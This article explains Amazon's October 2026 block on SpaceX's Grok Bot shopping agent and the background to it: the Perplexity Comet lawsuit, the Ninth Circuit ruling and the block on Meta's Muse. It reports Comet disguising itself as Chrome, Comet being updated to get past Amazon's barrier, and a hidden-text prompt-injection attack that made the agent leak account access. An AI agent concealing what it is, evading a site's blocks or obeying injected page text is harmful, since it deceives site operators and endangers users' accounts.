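# Elon Musk's response to Amazon's block on Grok Bot and his talk of a rival store

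## Grok Bot, shopping agents and how Amazon earns money from its store

On 15 October 2026, users of the social network X complained that Amazon had stopped Grok Bot from placing orders in its store. Grok Bot is an AI agent from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company. Musk told users to have the bot shop elsewhere and wrote that "maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon". He announced no concrete plans, according to Mullick's *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor* (2026).

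### What a shopping agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing a site and placing an order, rather than only answering questions. A shopping agent is an AI agent that finds, compares or buys goods. It is an outside agent to a store if another company made it.

Suppose a user asks such an agent for a desk lamp that costs about $40 and arrives by Friday. The agent turns the request into conditions it can check, here a price, a type of product and a delivery date. It opens a web browser, searches one or more stores and reads the result pages much as a person would, though it can read far more of them. It compares the lamps on price, reviews and delivery, then either picks one or gives the user a short list. At the checkout, it continues as a guest if the store allows that and otherwise signs in to the user's account. It fills in the address, pays,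 and tells the user the total and the delivery date.

An agent can ask for the user's approval when choosing the lamp, when paying, or both. It could also complete the whole purchase without asking, depending on how its maker built it and what the user has allowed. Grok Bot's arrangement is looser than that of Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. According to Stripe, a payments company, the user approves the total in the chat before every purchase, and Muse never has access to the underlying card details.

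### Grok Bot

SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, and X came with it. The AI unit signed its August announcements as SpaceXAI. By mid-October, when *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) described the unit's new subscription, it had been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

The unit launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026, for subscribers to three of its plans. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents the product as a team of "AI teammates" that a user messages like colleagues. In its office examples, one bot updates sales records, another processes invoices, and a third reproduces a software bug and files the report. Ten days later the company opened the product to more plans. The examples in SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) are a little closer to shopping. One bot buys a web domain for the site it has built,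 and another files refund claims and follows them through. Grok Bot is therefore a general tool that acts as a shopping agent when its user asks it to buy something.

Since 12 October, new customers have bought Grok Bot as part of The X Subscription, a bundle that also covers the Grok chatbot, extra features on X, and the coding tool Cursor, whose maker SpaceX was buying for $60 billion. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists paid plans at $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month. The free and $8 plans don't include Grok Bot, so new customers pay at least $30 a month for it. The $100 and $200 plans mostly add more usage. Grok Bot draws on the same weekly allowance as Cursor and the Grok apps, so using it to shop leaves less for them.

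According to Cursor's *Grok Bot*, each user gets a cloud computer with a browser, a file system and a terminal, which all of that user's bots share. Work continues there after the user closes the laptop. Stores therefore receive a bot's visits from a data centre instead of the customer's home, and some sites refuse such traffic. According to the 12 November 2026 version of SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, the user can get round this by taking over the cloud computer and signing in by hand, or by switching on a setting that routes the bot's traffic through the user's own machine, "so sites see your own connection". In the same answer, SpaceXSI warns that sites may block automation and says the bot should pass any CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) to the user and not try to get past it. That policy is slightly at odds with the routing setting, which removes one of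 the signs by which a store can tell an agent from a customer.

### Approval and payment

*Approvals, security, and privacy*, a SpaceXSI help page (version of 23 November 2026), explains how Grok Bot gets consent for its actions. Before the bot acts, an AI-based check called Auto Review looks at the proposed action. Most actions go ahead. When one needs consent, a card appears in the chat with the details, and the user can allow the action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. Users can also write their own rules in plain words, such as that the bot must ask before any purchase, and SpaceXSI recommends explicit limits on purchases. Only the user's own messages count as requests, so the bot should ignore the words "order the deluxe model" on a product page.

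Payment is an exception if the user has saved a card in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and cards. The bot then fills in the card at the checkout "without a separate approval each time". A user who wants to approve every payment can leave the card out of Vault and type it into a secure form when the bot asks. Saved passwords are better protected than saved cards, because the software fills them into the page without showing them to the model. In the Grok Bot app, the bot can see a saved card's number and security code because it has to type them.

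Stripe says that Link, its digital wallet, also helps power Grok Bot's payments. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how the wallet works. The agent asks to spend a certain amount, the user reviews and approves the request on the web or in an app, and the agent receives either a card number that works once or a token that does the same job. It never gets the real card details. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains that the agent uses the one-time number at stores with an ordinary card form, while stores with a suitable Stripe integration can take a token. A one-time number is of little use to a thief once it has been used. It is not clear when a Grok Bot purchase goes through Link and when it uses a card from Vault. This matters to the user because Link requires approval for each payment, while the Vault route has no such step built in.

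Musk described a simpler method than either, which was to "just take a picture of your credit card" and send it to the bot, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice* (2026). He showed off a purchase of his own on 10 October 2026. The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES* reports that he had asked Grok to find and buy Star Wars LEGO sets suitable for young children. The order came to $241.34. People mocked him afterwards, mostly over his screenshots, which included address details. Musk denied that the address was his home, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026). On 15 October a user reported that he had sent Grok Bot a photo of his card and that it had booked him a flight, according to DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute. Musk then promised that SpaceX would cover losses from the bot's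 mistakes.

This is nearly the opposite of the company's written advice, at least as of November, when its help page had a section headed "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". A photo puts the full card into the conversation and doesn't add an approval step. But the difference between a photo and a card saved in Vault is smaller than it seems, because the model can read the number in both cases and a saved card doesn't need new consent either. The safer choices are Link and the secure form without saving the card. Both add a step to each purchase, and Musk was promoting purchases without that step.

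### What Amazon earns from a visit

Amazon makes money from its store in several ways. It buys goods from suppliers and resells them, keeping the difference in price. It also lets other businesses sell through the store and charges them a commission on each sale, plus further fees if Amazon stores and ships the goods. Finally, it sells advertising, such as sponsored listings that display a seller's product prominently in search results. The seller typically pays each time a shopper clicks on the listing, whether or not the shopper buys.

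Amazon's advertising revenue was $68.635 billion in 2025, according to DoNews, which cites the company's annual results. That is about $188 million a day. The total includes display and video advertising, so not all of it depends on people searching the store. *Is Elon Musk About to Create the Next Amazon?* (Duprey, 2026) puts Amazon's overall revenue at $200.61 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Comparing the two by revenue understates advertising's contribution to profit, because Amazon has to buy, store and ship a lamp before it can earn anything from selling one, while showing a sponsored listing costs it next to nothing by comparison.

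Suppose the $40 lamp from the earlier example comes from an outside seller on Amazon, which charges the seller a 15% commission and $1 for each click on a sponsored listing. These rates are illustrative, not Amazon's actual ones. One customer searches Amazon without an agent, clicks on two sponsored lamps, and buys the second. The other sends an agent that goes straight to the checkout with a lamp already chosen.

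| Amazon's income from the order | Person who searches | Agent that goes straight to checkout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, 15% of $40 | $6 | $6 |
| Two clicks on sponsored listings | $2 | $0 |
| Total | $8 | $6 |

Amazon still earns its commission but loses the advertising money. Half of that money would have come from the seller of the lamp the person looked at but did not buy. The advertising business is so attractive partly because Amazon also collects from sellers who don't make the sale.

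Real agents will not always behave like the one in the table. An agent that searches Amazon's pages loads the same sponsored listings as a person, and may well click on one. Amazon would then keep earning the $2 for a while. But sellers pay for a prominent place because it sways people. If agents choose on price and reviews regardless of position, sellers will have less and less reason to pay for it.

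Amazon can also lose the whole $8, because an agent can compare many stores at once and may find the lamp for $37 elsewhere. The deeper threat, according to DoNews, is that a shopper who relies on an agent may never open Amazon, and the agent's maker, not the store, becomes the first to learn what the shopper wants.

Blocking agents does not remove that danger and may well make it worse. With the same invented numbers, if 100 customers would each have sent an agent to buy the lamp on Amazon, Amazon earns $600 by letting the agents in. If it blocks them, it earns $8 from each customer who comes back in person and nothing from those who let the agent buy elsewhere. Blocking therefore pays only if more than 75 of the 100 come back. That threshold falls if ad clicks cost more and rises if the commission is higher. Amazon gives other reasons for its blocks, namely security and agents that do not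 identify themselves, and this arithmetic has no bearing on whether those reasons are sound. But it shows why a store with a large advertising business and very loyal customers might refuse an agent that brings it orders, and why a smaller shop with neither would probably welcome one.

### Amazon's own assistant

Amazon runs a shopping agent of its own, so it does not object to such agents as such. In 2024 it introduced Rufus, an assistant inside the store that searched for products, compared prices and summarised reviews. Amazon later let Rufus add goods to the basket, reorder past purchases, and buy an item automatically once the price fell to a level the customer had set. In May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, to form Alexa for Shopping, which can draw on a customer's earlier conversations, purchases and preferences, and can buy from some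 other retailers' sites on the customer's behalf.

A customer who asks Amazon's own assistant for a lamp, rather than an outside agent, can still see a listing that a seller has paid for, and Amazon still learns what the customer was looking for. Alexa for Shopping can promote sponsored products, and in June 2026 Amazon also began placing advertisements inside conversations with Alexa.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that over 350 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months, and that users in the United States spend on average over 40% more per order than non-users. Duprey quotes both figures. The merged assistant has existed only since May, so the user count presumably includes people who used Rufus before the merger.

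Jassy's 40% figure compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who did not, and those groups probably differ in other ways, so it doesn't show how much the assistant itself changed spending. More people want advice before buying a $200 vacuum cleaner than before reordering a $10 tube of toothpaste. If customers use the assistant mainly for purchases like the vacuum cleaner, its users will have larger orders even if it never changes anybody's mind. Keen Amazon customers may also be more likely both to try a new feature and to place large orders. The figure also measures spending per order, which can rise without any increase in total spending, as when a customer places one $100 order instead of two $50 orders.

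To measure the assistant's effect on spending, Amazon would have to offer it to only a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves spent over some months, including customers who ignored the offer. The difference might be large, or it might be a small fraction of 40%.

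## How Amazon came to block outside agents, from 2025 to September 2026

Amazon had been turning away outside agents for over a year before Grok Bot's users ran into trouble. It first listed AI companies' crawlers in a public file, then sued Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet browser, and in September 2026 blocked Meta's Muse.

### The listings in robots.txt

A crawler is a program that visits web pages in bulk and copies them, for example to build a search index or train an AI model. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. In the simplest case, one line gives a crawler's name and the next contains a slash, which stands for the whole site. If the crawler's owner respects the convention, the crawler checks this file first and does not visit the site's pages if it finds such an entry under its name.

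In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file, including some from Meta, Google, Huawei and the French AI company Mistral. The trade publication Modern Retail (2025) credited the discovery to Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst. He thought Amazon wanted to stop AI companies from training models on its data, but that it was too late because ChatGPT and other systems had already been trained on it.

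Kaziukėnas also spotted the next change, in November. Amazon had already listed GPTBot, which collects pages for training OpenAI's models. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI's ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025), Amazon then added OAI-SearchBot, which supplies OpenAI's search engine, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. ChatGPT-User is much closer to a shopping agent than GPTBot is, because it opens a page, such as one for a desk lamp, in response to a particular person's request.

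A listing in robots.txt is only a request. Some companies choose to honour it, and those that don't will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know Amazon's wishes. But the file can't block a connection, so Amazon needs other tools against a crawler that ignores it. The file also works only if programs identify themselves truthfully, because one that presents itself as an ordinary browser won't match any name on the list. An agent built into a browser on a customer's laptop may never check the file, just as Chrome doesn't when a person types in an address.

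Other large retailers were more open to outside agents that autumn. Walmart, Etsy and merchants on Shopify had agreed to sell through ChatGPT, and Target was about to launch an app inside it. Andy Jassy told investors that Amazon was "having conversations" with the makers of shopping agents and expected to find ways to work with them, though he complained that many agents got prices, delivery times and stock wrong. Modern Retail reported that Amazon took nearly 40% of online spending in the United States and that 90% of its shoppers began their searches on its own site. Kaziukėnas saw no benefit in outside agents for a store in that position and expected the blocks to continue for the time being.

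Amazon listed Google's and OpenAI's crawlers in robots.txt, and it sued Perplexity. That suit was its first legal action against an AI company over shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Some later reports say Amazon also sued Google and OpenAI, but there is no sign of a complaint against either.

### The quarrel with Perplexity

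Amazon and Perplexity had a dispute before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing Amazon orders for its subscribers through "Buy with Pro", using a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that this broke Amazon's Prime membership terms and made returns difficult for customers, because their purchases were in Perplexity's accounts. Perplexity stopped and, according to Amazon, also promised to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms.

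In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser much like Chrome, with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. After detecting the agent there anyway, Amazon contacted Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, on 4 August 2025. He replied that Comet was not "agentic", according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours, Kaba wrote, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

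Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. Perplexity responded with a blog post accusing Amazon of "bullying", and on 4 November Amazon sued in a federal court in Northern California. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful for involving "code rather than a lockpick".

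The letter had relied heavily on Amazon's Conditions of Use, the contract terms that customers accept. But Amazon at first sued under two anti-hacking laws instead, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. This was probably because a contract claim would most obviously target the customers who had agreed to the terms, and Amazon would not want to sue its customers. It could bring a hacking claim directly against Perplexity.

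### Posing as Chrome

A browser sends a site a short line of text that identifies the browser, called the user-agent string, with every page request. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon's complaint describes the result as an agent that "covertly poses as a human customer".

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary by a former Mozilla employee, is less critical. Many sites adjust their pages to the browser named in the user-agent string, often badly, so a new browser that gives only its own name may receive broken pages. Browser makers have long avoided this by including each other's names in their strings, and Chrome's contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". Comet is also built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, so pages made for Chrome should work in it.

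This is a good reason for Comet to send Chrome's string while a person is browsing, but a weaker answer to Amazon, which wanted to know when an agent had taken over. Perplexity could have kept the Chrome string and added a word to it whenever the Assistant was active. It had an obvious motive not to, because Amazon could then have blocked every request containing that word. Amazon asked Perplexity both to be transparent and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents, and meeting the first demand would have given Amazon the means to enforce the second.

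Amazon also raised security concerns. An agent that reads web pages is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an image and the AI model follows them as if they came from the user. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated such an attack on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, hidden text on the page led the agent to give away access to the user's Perplexity account and email from Gmail. On Amazon, a dishonest seller might hide instructions in a product photo that lead the agent to buy the wrong lamp or post a fake review. Educated Guesswork treats the danger as real but no worse than a serious flaw in an ordinary browser, and doubts that it alone would have made Amazon sue.

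### The injunction of March 2026

Along with its complaint, Amazon requested a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case is pending. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney indicated at the hearing that the decision was a close call, and granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. In a short written order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also found that Amazon's response had cost well over $5,000, the minimum loss for a private claim under the CFAA. Much of that was staff time for tools to detect and block Comet. According to Cooley's *Court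 Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to delete the customer data they had collected there.

A customer may let a friend use their Amazon account, but the customer's permission was not enough in this case. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind her. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends inside Facebook, with the users' consent. Facebook put up technical blocks and sent a letter telling Power to stop, but Power carried on. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable because the consent of Facebook's users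 could not replace Facebook's own permission once Facebook had withdrawn it.

Amazon's account of Comet closely matches the facts of that case. Amazon says customers let the agent into their accounts, Amazon told Perplexity to stop and put up a barrier, and a new version of Comet got past it. Kaba's letter cites the case and quotes its warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney had suspended it for seven days, and Perplexity appealed the day after she issued it. By 17 March the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

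### Who "accesses" the store

Three judges heard the appeal in June and ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan D. Smith wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney had concentrated on authorization, but Smith asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

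The answer depends on how data travels when somebody shops with Comet. Suppose the user wants a desk lamp:

1. The user asks the Assistant for a lamp that costs about $40.
2. Comet, which runs on the user's laptop, requests a page from Amazon. Amazon sends the page to the laptop.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the laptop to Perplexity's servers.
4. An AI model on those servers works out what to do next, such as opening the second lamp in the results, and sends the instruction back to the laptop.
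5. Comet opens the lamp's page, which means that the laptop sends Amazon another request.

Perplexity's servers exchange data with the laptop throughout but never contact Amazon's servers. Smith took the clearest description of this from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed jointly with Mozilla and others.

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without Apple being thought to have entered Amazon's store. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages and fills in forms, whereas the Assistant moves around the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity was responsible for what it did.

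Smith first considered whether the Assistant, Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had said in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, that accessing a computer means entering the system or part of it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers people and companies, and Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but he held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers. That left the user, who had entered the store with the Assistant's help.

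Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity were committing a federal offence whenever Comet opened an Amazon account, a customer who had asked it to do so might be guilty of helping. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted to criminalise shopping with a browser.

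The argument about customers is persuasive. The one about Perplexity is less persuasive, because Smith replies only briefly to Amazon's best point, that Perplexity's servers choose each step. The court treated Comet like someone who gives a friend in a shop directions over the phone and so hasn't entered the shop. But Comet is somewhere between that and steering a remote-controlled robot through the shop, which is much closer to entering it. The user sets the goal, Perplexity's model picks the clicks, and the user's laptop carries them out.

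Power Ventures was the main obstacle, since a three-judge panel can't normally overrule an earlier decision of its own court. Smith wrote that the two cases differ "in several respects". In 2016 the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether it was authorized to do so. He also observed that the court's description of the facts implied that Power itself had reached Facebook's servers, whereas Perplexity had not itself reached Amazon's. So the panel could leave in place the earlier ruling on consent, under which users' permission doesn't protect a company that enters a site's computers after the site has told it to stay out.

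Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a district court refused in 2022 to hold a company liable under the CFAA for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to people's own computers. Smith did not think this case settled the matter either, because the extension only recorded data while people used Facebook normally, and the Assistant appeared to do more.

Amazon had a stronger argument under the California statute. It covers a person who causes access as well as one who gains it, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Each instruction from Perplexity's servers leads to a click, and each click sends input to Amazon. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader than the federal one, but held that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was again the user. He doesn't explain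 why Perplexity could not also have caused the access, which is probably the weakest step in the opinion.

Amazon had little evidence of harm. Its witnesses said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. Smith found this vague and questioned how much customers would blame Amazon for the choices of an agent they had decided to use. Amazon's security expert described only one risk involving a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Smith also thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

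Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor", and he welcomed the new one as a better precedent. He warned that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet" because legal questions remained.

### What the ruling left open

Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access", to Comet, and to the evidence in front of him. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, and sent the case back to Chesney. It did not order Amazon to admit anyone, so Amazon was still free to detect Comet and block it by technical means. Perplexity was also free, for the moment, to keep trying to get in.

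Much of the reasoning depends on Comet running on the customer's own computer. Grok Bot runs on a cloud computer that SpaceX provides, and Muse also has its own computer and browser in the cloud. When either opens an Amazon page, the request comes from a machine that the agent's maker supplies, so Amazon has a stronger argument that the maker has entered its servers. Smith explicitly left room for a different result where a company gains entry through the way it controls its agent. The August ruling may therefore protect Perplexity much better than it protects Meta or SpaceX.

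Older cases about online services support both sides. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses two of them in a comment below McCarthy's article. In *Cablevision*, a company offered video recording as a remote service, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By that logic, someone who sends Grok Bot to Amazon is the one who visits the store, whoever owns the computer. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, from 2007, the defendant supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets quickly, and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what the makers of agents do for their users. At some point a maker will do enough to count as the visitor, but nobody yet knows how much that is.

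If the user is the visitor, the user may also be the one who broke the rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's customers. The panel's concern about criminal liability suggests that it would not have welcomed such claims, but it did not decide the question. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

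Amazon's Conditions of Use already require agents to identify themselves, so a customer who sends in an agent that hides what it is may be in breach of contract, even if nobody has hacked anything. Amazon could respond by warning the customer or closing the account. To win damages from Perplexity, Amazon would have to show either that Perplexity had itself accepted the terms, as the holder of the accounts behind "Buy with Pro" may have done, or that Perplexity had wrongfully led customers to break them. The second would be a tort claim (one for a civil wrong other than breach of contract), and Smith said the panel was not deciding whether Perplexity could face such claims.

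Amazon first tried to get the ruling overturned. Later in August it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the panel's decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

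Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how Comet's traffic travels, the accusation could be as important as the contract claims. The panel ruled for Perplexity on the understanding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and said it was not deciding what would follow if the facts were different. The amended complaint is the latest reported step in the case.

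### The block on Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, two days before the Ninth Circuit ruled against Amazon for the second time. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes Meta as the third large company, after Google and Microsoft, to send shopping agents to other businesses' websites.

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, 12 days after the launch. Todd Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People who sent Muse to Amazon.com got a popup in which Amazon stated that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". They could still shop on Amazon themselves, and the block did not affect other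 stores.

The popup's wording fits the legal position after August. Amazon reminded customers of a contract they had accepted, without accusing anyone of hacking. Smith's footnote had left Amazon this kind of control. Unlike an entry in robots.txt, this measure also stopped the agent.

Amazon's general position was that agents should operate openly and that stores should decide whether to take part. According to Constantin, it also complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to capture and keep customers' usernames and passwords.

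Before Amazon complained, Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to Meta, whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, and the agent can use it from there without seeing it. Both companies could be right, because Amazon was objecting to Meta holding the credentials, while Meta was describing whether the agent can read them. Meta's description confirms that it stores them.

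Meta's design gives some protection against prompt injection. If the AI model never receives a password, a hidden instruction on a web page can't make the model reveal it. But the model can still act inside an account once it has signed in, so an attacker might get the model to order something without learning the password. The design also doesn't reduce the risk that someone breaks into the storage itself. That risk depends on how Meta protects the stored passwords, which can't be judged from an assurance in a launch announcement.

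Amazon made two further accusations to Business Insider, and Constantin also reported them. It said that Muse scraped data from customers' accounts, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products without regard to their shopping history. The scraping charge is hard to judge without knowing what Muse copied and kept, because any agent has to read some account data, such as a delivery address, to place an order. The second accusation is about the quality of the shopping, much like the complaint for which Smith had found little evidence in August. An agent that knows its user well might also pick more suitable products than Amazon recommends.

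Meta's announcement did not address the complaints about notice and identification. The company did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment on the block.

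## 15 October 2026: the block and what Musk said

### The evidence for a block

Three and a half weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, an X user posted a screenshot that pointed to a similar block on Grok Bot. A warning had appeared when he asked the bot to buy something on Amazon. According to 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, the warning said that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated terms he had accepted, and the bot could no longer open the site. Anadolu Ajansı's *Elon Musk, Amazon'a rakip bir girişim başlatma fikrini gündeme getirdi*, a report from Turkey's state news agency, gives almost the same wording for the warning and says that users see it when they try to order from Amazon through Grok Bot.

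The warning closely matches the popup that Amazon had been showing to Muse's users. This is mostly a reason to believe the screenshot, since Amazon would naturally reuse its own wording. A hoaxer could have copied the popup's text, which had been in the news for weeks, but a hoax seems unlikely because Amazon had already turned away several other agents. Musk, whose company could have checked, also responded as if the block were real.

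The warning, as reported, doesn't mention Grok Bot or SpaceX, so Amazon may never have made a decision about Grok Bot specifically. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store before it blocked Muse, but it is not known whether it made a similar request to SpaceX. Grok Bot may have triggered a general filter, because its visits come from a data centre and a browser controlled by a model may click and scroll in ways that people don't. SpaceX would probably have to negotiate if Amazon singled out its bot, whereas a technical change might be enough to get past a general filter. Amazon would presumably see such a change as the sort of evasion it had accused Perplexity of.

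Most news reports cite a complaint from another post, by the user @thecsguy. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk floats an Amazon rival after Grok bots get blocked* (2026) reproduces the post in full. He wrote that Amazon was blocking Grok bots from ordering, and that he was "watching this one closely" because one of his own bots handled only his Amazon returns.

@thecsguy did not say that Amazon had refused his bot. His post reads as if he were commenting on other people's trouble and feared he might be next. But some reports described him as a victim of the block. Sakshi Post (2026), an Indian news site, says he claimed that Amazon was blocking his own bot from placing orders, and 字母榜 describes him as at a loss about what to do with it. @thecsguy is therefore a second-hand source on the block, and the screenshot is better evidence.

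His post gives better evidence of when the block began. Nobody would keep a bot for Amazon returns if Amazon had always blocked it, so Grok Bot could probably use the store for at least part of the two months since its launch. This suggests the block was new in mid-October, or had at least reached more users by then.

The extent of Amazon's block is less clear. @thecsguy mentioned only orders, while 字母榜 described a bot that could not enter the site. Either block would stop a bot from buying a desk lamp, but a bot that handles returns would still work only if the block was limited to the checkout.

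Amazon does not appear to have confirmed any block on Grok Bot. Moneywise, a personal finance site, reported that neither Amazon nor Musk had replied to it. Many reports relied instead on what Amazon had said about Muse in September. Sakshi Post, for example, explained the restrictions using Amazon's complaints about Meta. The complaint about customers' credentials might also apply to SpaceX, since Grok Bot's Vault stores logins too. But the complaints don't show whether SpaceX had given Amazon notice or whether Grok Bot identified itself to the store.

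### Musk's advice to buy elsewhere

Musk first responded by suggesting that the user have Grok Bot buy from other sites, where it could also find cheaper goods, according to a Chinese-language report by 字母榜. Other outlets also reported the advice, including Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies. The English phrase "just have your bot buy it somewhere else" is @thecsguy's paraphrase of Musk's answer. Musk quoted @thecsguy's post at 8:52 a.m. Eastern time, so he must have given the advice before then.

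The advice was practical for most new purchases, because a user whose bot could not get into Amazon could send it to many other stores. Two days earlier, according to 字母榜, Shopify had opened its catalogue to more AI agents. Compatible agents could search over a billion products from the merchants that use its software, fill a basket and pay. It is unclear whether Grok Bot could use Shopify's new connection or had to go through the merchants' ordinary web pages.

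The claim about prices is harder to accept as a general rule. An agent that compares many stores will sometimes find a lower listed price than Amazon's, but delivery charges can cancel the saving. Suppose a lamp costs $40 on Amazon, with free delivery for a Prime member, and $37 at another store that charges $5 for delivery. The second lamp costs $2 more in total. It may also arrive later, and the customer has to trust an unfamiliar shop with an address and perhaps a card number. Whether Musk's claim holds will depend on the product and on how well the bot accounts for these differences.

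The advice did not help @thecsguy, because a customer who starts shopping elsewhere still has to return Amazon purchases through Amazon. If the block covered the whole site, he would have to handle his returns by hand.

This advice threatened Amazon more than most complaints about its blocks did. In the earlier example with invented numbers, blocking agents paid off only if more than 75 of every 100 affected customers came back to shop without an agent. Musk was encouraging them not to come back. He couldn't make them leave, but he owns the network where they were complaining, and they were already paying for a bot that could shop elsewhere.

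### "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon"

@thecsguy ended his post by asking whether people would switch stores for the sake of their bot, and then asked Musk whether it was time for "an X Shop". At 8:52 a.m. Eastern, Musk shared the post and added one sentence: "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon 🤔".

The user wrote everything else in the exchange, including the name "X Shop", which Musk neither repeated nor rejected. Mullick attributes the name to other users in the discussion, but it was already in the post that Musk quoted.

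The remark is slightly at odds with the advice before it, because if Grok Bot can already find the same goods for less at other stores, its users don't need a new one. SpaceX might still want one for its own benefit. 24/7 Wall St. argues that a company whose agents are turned away by other stores has a clear incentive to build a storefront and keep the sales for itself. This is a sensible account of SpaceX's interests, but Musk didn't make the argument, and it is little evidence of whether he was serious.

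24/7 Wall St. also took the post's likes on X as a signal that the comment was "more than a passing thought". When the site recorded it, the post had 834 replies, 348 reposts and about 2,600 likes. But likes only show how readers reacted, and many people will like a joke at Amazon's expense, or the idea of a rival store, without knowing or caring whether anybody will build one.

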